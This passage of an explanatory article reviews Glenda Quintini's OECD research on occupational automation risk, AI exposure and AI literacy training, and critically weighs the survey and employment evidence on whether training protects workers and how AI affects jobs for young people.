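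The check also can't show which of the three estimates, 47%, 14% or 9%, is right. It tests whether Nedelkoska and Quintini ranked occupations in roughly the right order, and a forecaster who thought every job twice as risky could have produced the same ranking. Growing employment doesn't refute any of the three figures either, because they are about what machines could technically do. Arntz and colleagues had already argued that this differs from job losses because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

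Workers with little education are the main concern. In 2012, 74% of them were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of the highly educated, and by 2019 they had become even more concentrated in the riskiest ones. Their employment rate kept pace with that of other groups, largely because their share of the working-age population had fallen by 4 percentage points.

### From jobs to skills

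In her next study, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (Lassébie and Quintini, 2022), Quintini stopped using the 2013 labels. She and Lassébie asked experts from several fields of AI to rate how far technology could replicate each of about 100 skills and abilities, then used O\*NET to see which of these each occupation needs.

This is a better question to ask an expert. Someone who builds robots may know little about what a paralegal does, but can judge whether a machine has good manual dexterity. It also avoids having to use a regression to estimate the importance of each bottleneck from 70 yes-or-no answers. The drawback is that O\*NET describes occupations, so the two mechanics again get the same score.

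The experts thought that AI could now replicate several high-level cognitive skills. Highly skilled occupations were still rated as less at risk, because they also require skills that remained hard to automate. Even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18 to 27% of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable. Lassébie and Quintini concluded that these jobs would not disappear completely, but that workers would have to retrain as machines took over some of their tasks. That seems reasonable, but these percentages don't measure working time. If people spend most of the day using the highly automatable skills, the employer may need far fewer of them.

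A similar number caused some confusion in July 2023, when newspapers reported that the OECD thought 27% of jobs were at high risk from AI. That figure seems to be the share of employment in the occupations at highest risk of automation, from AI and other technologies together. It is different from the 27% of skills, and it doesn't mean that 27% of jobs will disappear. It also doesn't measure exposure to AI. Green (2023) explains in *Artificial intelligence and jobs* that exposure is the overlap between what a job involves and what AI can do, and that it may end up helping the worker. Managers, business professionals and engineers are among the most exposed to AI, while the risk of automation is highest in low-skilled jobs.

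Some of the listed bottlenecks to automation have held up better than others. Lassébie and Quintini published in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so their experts were judging older systems. Originality was a bottleneck in 2013 and 2018, but by late 2026 AI has proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and it is hard to still count originality as a bottleneck for work that produces a text, a proof or a program. Persuasion and negotiation are less clear. A language model can bargain in writing, but Garg and colleagues found that tasks were harder to automate when they depended on trusted relationships and local knowledge, which a good argument doesn't replace. Dexterity has held up best. Robots can pick and pack parts in factory trials, but plumbing in an unfamiliar house is much harder. If these judgments are right, the 2018 estimates are probably now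 too low for office work, and the finding that most needs retesting is that risk falls steadily with education.

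## What does she say governments should do about AI and training?

Quintini's advice to governments follows from her automation research. She expects technology to change more jobs than it destroys, so she wants adults to be able to train throughout their working lives. She also wants governments to concentrate on low-skilled workers, who now train the least. She has held this position since at least 2019, when she talked mostly about helping people move out of automatable jobs. By 2024 she was talking about teaching ordinary workers to use AI.

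### From retraining to AI literacy

In her slides for the Brussels conference of November 2019, Quintini called fears of mass technological unemployment "likely exaggerated" but said many jobs would change significantly. In Britain and Germany, employment had already moved away from occupations with a lot of manual work, and social and analytical tasks had become more important within existing jobs. Between 2011 and 2016, about 60% of regions gained jobs mainly in the less automatable occupations, while 22% lost jobs, mainly in the more automatable ones.

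She suggested different policies for different regions. Where employment was growing but the new jobs were risky, governments should help firms adopt digital technology. Where employment was falling but the remaining work was becoming safer, workers would need help changing jobs, and the region would need new jobs for them. Her measures for adult learning included career guidance, training leave, recognition of what people already know, levies on employers and larger subsidies for the low-skilled. She also warned that retraining for a new job is hard, especially for people with few skills.

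AI could also be a way to deliver training. In February 2021 the OECD held a panel session on how AI might identify what a person needs to learn, tailor the course and assess the results. Her page on the OECD's AI policy site, *Glenda Quintini*, includes the recording but doesn't specify her role in the session. The organisers worried that cost and complexity would limit such tools to a few people. Cheap chatbots have since weakened that objection, though they don't give workers more time to study.

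By 2024 she was emphasising AI literacy. At a summit on lifelong learning in Singapore, she said that around a third of the workforce will have to work with AI, though not as "coders", according to FE News' *OECD's Glenda Quintini discusses AI Literacy and Productivity at GLLS2024*. The figure probably comes from work by her OECD colleague Green. *Bridging the AI skills gap*, an OECD policy brief, cites Green's finding that one in three job vacancies is highly exposed to AI but only about 1% require specialised AI skills. A highly exposed vacancy isn't quite the same as a worker who will have to use AI, but the contrast between a third and 1% explains why she wants general courses.

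AI literacy has no official definition. The OECD's *Adult training supply to support AI adoption and use* describes it as understanding, using and monitoring AI tools critically, without necessarily being able to build them. Hungary's "AI challenge", for example, is an online course that takes two or three hours, and 300,000 people completed it in the autumn of 2022–23. Britain's Skills Bootcamps, by contrast, last up to 16 weeks, and the one on data and AI prepares people for a first job as a data technician.

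AI literacy courses and retraining help different people. An accountant whose firm has bought an AI system can use a short course on where it makes mistakes. A packer whose employer is about to install a robot would get little from that course and needs the slower retraining that Quintini described in 2019. The jobs at highest risk of automation are mostly not the ones most exposed to AI, so AI literacy courses can't replace retraining.

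### The argument she made in Turin

Quintini set out her case most fully at a workshop in Turin in March 2025. She began by arguing in her slides that even the highest risk of automation is "not so high" and that employment is at a record level. AI creates some jobs directly, for the people who develop it, and she argued that it also creates jobs indirectly, citing faster employment growth in occupations more exposed to AI.

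But the benefits are uneven. Low-skilled jobs involve more skills that machines can replicate, and the people who use AI at work tend to be younger, male and better educated. Workers who have had training are more positive about AI's effects on their performance, enjoyment of work and health. Few courses cover AI, however, so she concluded that governments need to expand the supply, especially of courses in general AI literacy.

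The employment chart comes from Lane (2024), in *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?*, an OECD paper. The figures on training supply come from the 2024 report by Bahar and Moens, which Quintini supervised. Most of the data were already a few years old when she spoke:

| Claim | Evidence | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Employment is at a record high | Employment rates, ages 15 to 64 | 2012 and 2021 |
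| Exposed occupations have grown faster | Lane | 2012–22 |
| Low-skilled jobs involve more automatable skills | Expert ratings, apparently from Lassébie and Quintini | Before ChatGPT |
| Trained workers are more positive about AI | First OECD AI surveys | Early 2022 |
| Few countries fund general AI literacy | Questionnaire in Bahar and Moens | 2023 |

The claim about indirect job creation is the weakest. The exposed occupations might have grown for other reasons, such as rising education. Too few firms were using AI for it to explain much of the employment growth between 2012 and 2022. *Skills in the AI age*, an OECD report from July 2026, puts the share of businesses using AI at around 7% in 2021 and 20% in 2025. Bahar (2025) showed the same chart in November 2025 under a more careful heading, that employment in exposed occupations "has been growing", and called AI's effect on total employment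 unclear.

The evidence on trained workers has a similar problem. It comes from surveys of over 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Pearson (2025), in *Reaping and sharing the benefits of AI in the workforce*, reports that 79% of workers thought AI had improved their performance. But employers who pay for training are probably better employers in other ways too. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* shows that workers whose employers consulted them also reported better outcomes, so some of the apparent effect of training may come from good management.

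In its January 2026 post on skills, *Making AI work*, the OECD nevertheless wrote of training that "This investment pays off". It also wrote that around 40% of employers in manufacturing and finance who haven't adopted AI give skills as the main reason. That overstates the survey result. *AI and skills*, an OECD brief with the same statistic, reproduces the question, which was whether a lack of skills had *ever* been a barrier. Employers could name several barriers, and in Pearson's figures high costs (55%) ranked first, above skills (42%). Quintini's Turin slide more accurately called lack of skills "a barrier". The January post names no author, and *Skills in the AI age* lists the OECD as its author, so both show the organisation's position rather than hers.

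### How much AI training is there?

Of the 21 countries that answered the 2023 questionnaire, 14 reported publicly funded training programmes in AI. Seven had programmes in general AI literacy and nine had programmes for AI professionals, including Austria, Germany and Singapore, which had both. This breakdown covers only 13 countries, apparently because Costa Rica's programme was listed in neither category. Quintini concluded that most countries put more effort into training AI professionals than into general literacy. The difference between nine and seven is weak evidence for that, but the courses themselves support it better because they tend to teach advanced skills and require more prior knowledge than the average course.

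Bahar and Moens measured the supply of AI training by searching course catalogues in four countries for AI keywords. They found them in 5.5% of courses in Singapore, 2.5% in Germany, 0.6% in the United States and 0.3% in Australia. These percentages imply that the German catalogue lists over three million courses and the Singaporean one fewer than 50,000. The catalogues almost certainly don't all count courses the same way, so the ranking of countries doesn't mean much.

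The OECD considers the shares a likely lower bound, because a course can cover AI without mentioning it in its description, and because the catalogues leave out training that employers deliver themselves. Employer training is a large omission. At Deutsche Telekom, over 80,000 employees signed up for a five-week introduction to AI that began in 2023. But keyword searches also pick up courses that have little to do with AI, such as "Create Design Documents for Interactive Games" in Australia. Still, AI content was clearly rare in public catalogues, and people who get no training from an employer depend on those.

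Fifteen of the 21 countries offered workers or jobseekers financial help that they could spend on AI courses, but none tied it to AI. Only five offered relevant guidance on training. In *Bridging the AI skills gap*, the OECD recommends linking subsidies directly to AI skills, lowering entry requirements and offering more flexible courses. One argument against linking subsidies to AI is that the tools change quickly, so a government that pays only for AI courses may end up paying for lessons on outdated software. General subsidies with good advice would avoid that, though people with little education might then be less likely to choose AI courses.

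### Does training protect workers?

All this assumes that training makes workers harder to replace. Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Training, Automation, and Wages*. They used PIAAC data on over 90,000 workers in 37 countries and, like Nedelkoska and Quintini, estimated each worker's automation risk from the tasks that person does. Then they compared workers who had job training in the past year with those who hadn't.

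Because employers choose whom to train, Falck and colleagues compared workers within the same occupation, industry and country. They also reweighted the untrained workers to match the trained ones on education, numeracy scores and other characteristics. The average automation risk was 46%, and trained workers' risk was 4.7 percentage points lower than untrained workers', about the gap between an IT technician and an IT professional. Trained workers also earned 8.2% more per hour, and their lower risk accounted for roughly a fifth of that difference.

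The result held up in Germany, where interviewers questioned the same people again three and a half years later. Controlling for a worker's earlier risk reduced the estimate only slightly, which makes it less likely that the result arises just because employers train people whose jobs were already safer. But promotion could still explain it. A clerk who becomes a team leader may get a management course and start planning other people's work in the same year. Her estimated risk falls, but the promotion might have lowered it without the course.

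"Risk" here depends on which tasks Frey and Osborne's experts thought were hard to automate in 2013, and the survey data end in 2017. Falck and colleagues show that trained workers do more negotiating, teaching and complex problem solving, but not that they were more likely to keep their jobs. They also studied job training in general and didn't estimate the effect of AI courses separately.

Longer training had larger effects, and so did training that employers at least partly paid for. This is a problem for policy because most adult learning activities last less than a week, as Meierkord, Tusz and Quintini report in *Lifelong Learning in Limbo*, using the 2023 PIAAC survey. They also find that participation stagnated or fell in most countries over ten years. A two-hour AI literacy course may well be useful, but these findings can't establish that it protects anyone's job.

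### Are the exposed jobs still growing?

The aggregate figures still mostly support Quintini. The *Employment Outlook 2026* found employment at record highs, though unemployment was rising and job growth slowing, according to Business at OECD's *Closing the skills gap crucial to the business community*. On 1 December 2026 the OECD published the first results from a new round of its AI surveys, which covered over 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries and were no longer limited to manufacturing and finance. In *The employment impact of AI*, the OECD found no widespread job displacement.

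*ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) ("AI rarely leads to layoffs"), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 39% of employers who use AI increased their staff over the past year and 11% reduced it, while 12% of other employers reduced theirs. Of the employers who use AI, 71% expected it to have no effect on their headcount in the next year. Firms that adopt AI may have been growing anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that AI creates jobs, but it is hard to reconcile with mass displacement of workers.

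A separate survey is consistent with this. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

Young workers are the main exception. Among the firms that linked job cuts to AI, 47% told the OECD that junior staff had suffered more than experienced staff. Kommersant reports that 38% of these firms only stopped hiring, 28% only dismissed people and 31% did both. A hiring freeze mostly hurts people who don't yet have a job, and a survey of workers won't include them.

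The problem also shows up in employment figures. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19% below its expected level, according to the newsletter Gradient Flow, and young South Koreans have lost ground in exposed industries. The newsletter cautions against blaming AI for all of this, because higher interest rates, remote work and a slowdown in the technology industry occurred in the same period.

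In an August post, *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026), the OECD maintained that current evidence doesn't show that AI is responsible for young people's worsening prospects, partly because the trend began before ChatGPT. That is a good reason to think something else started the trend, but AI could still be a later cause. The losses in exposed American occupations and South Korean industries are what one would expect if AI were now contributing. The growth of exposed occupations up to 2022 is therefore a poor guide for someone looking for a first job in 2026. A policy that relies on employers to train their staff also has a gap, because graduates who can't get hired won't get that training.

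### Faster AI progress and AI safety

Quintini does not appear to have spoken publicly about keeping very capable AI systems under human control, or about how training policy should change if AI progress speeds up sharply. In her Turin slides she treats AI as a technology that changes which skills employers want. The OECD's idea of AI literacy includes ethics and awareness of possible harms, but as they apply to people using AI at work.

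In its brief *AI and skills*, the OECD acknowledges part of the difficulty, writing that its data often lag behind "the very rapid progress in AI" and that the newest figures in the brief date from late 2024. The brief does not name Quintini as an author. Its contact is Stijn Broecke, her former co-author on wage inequality.
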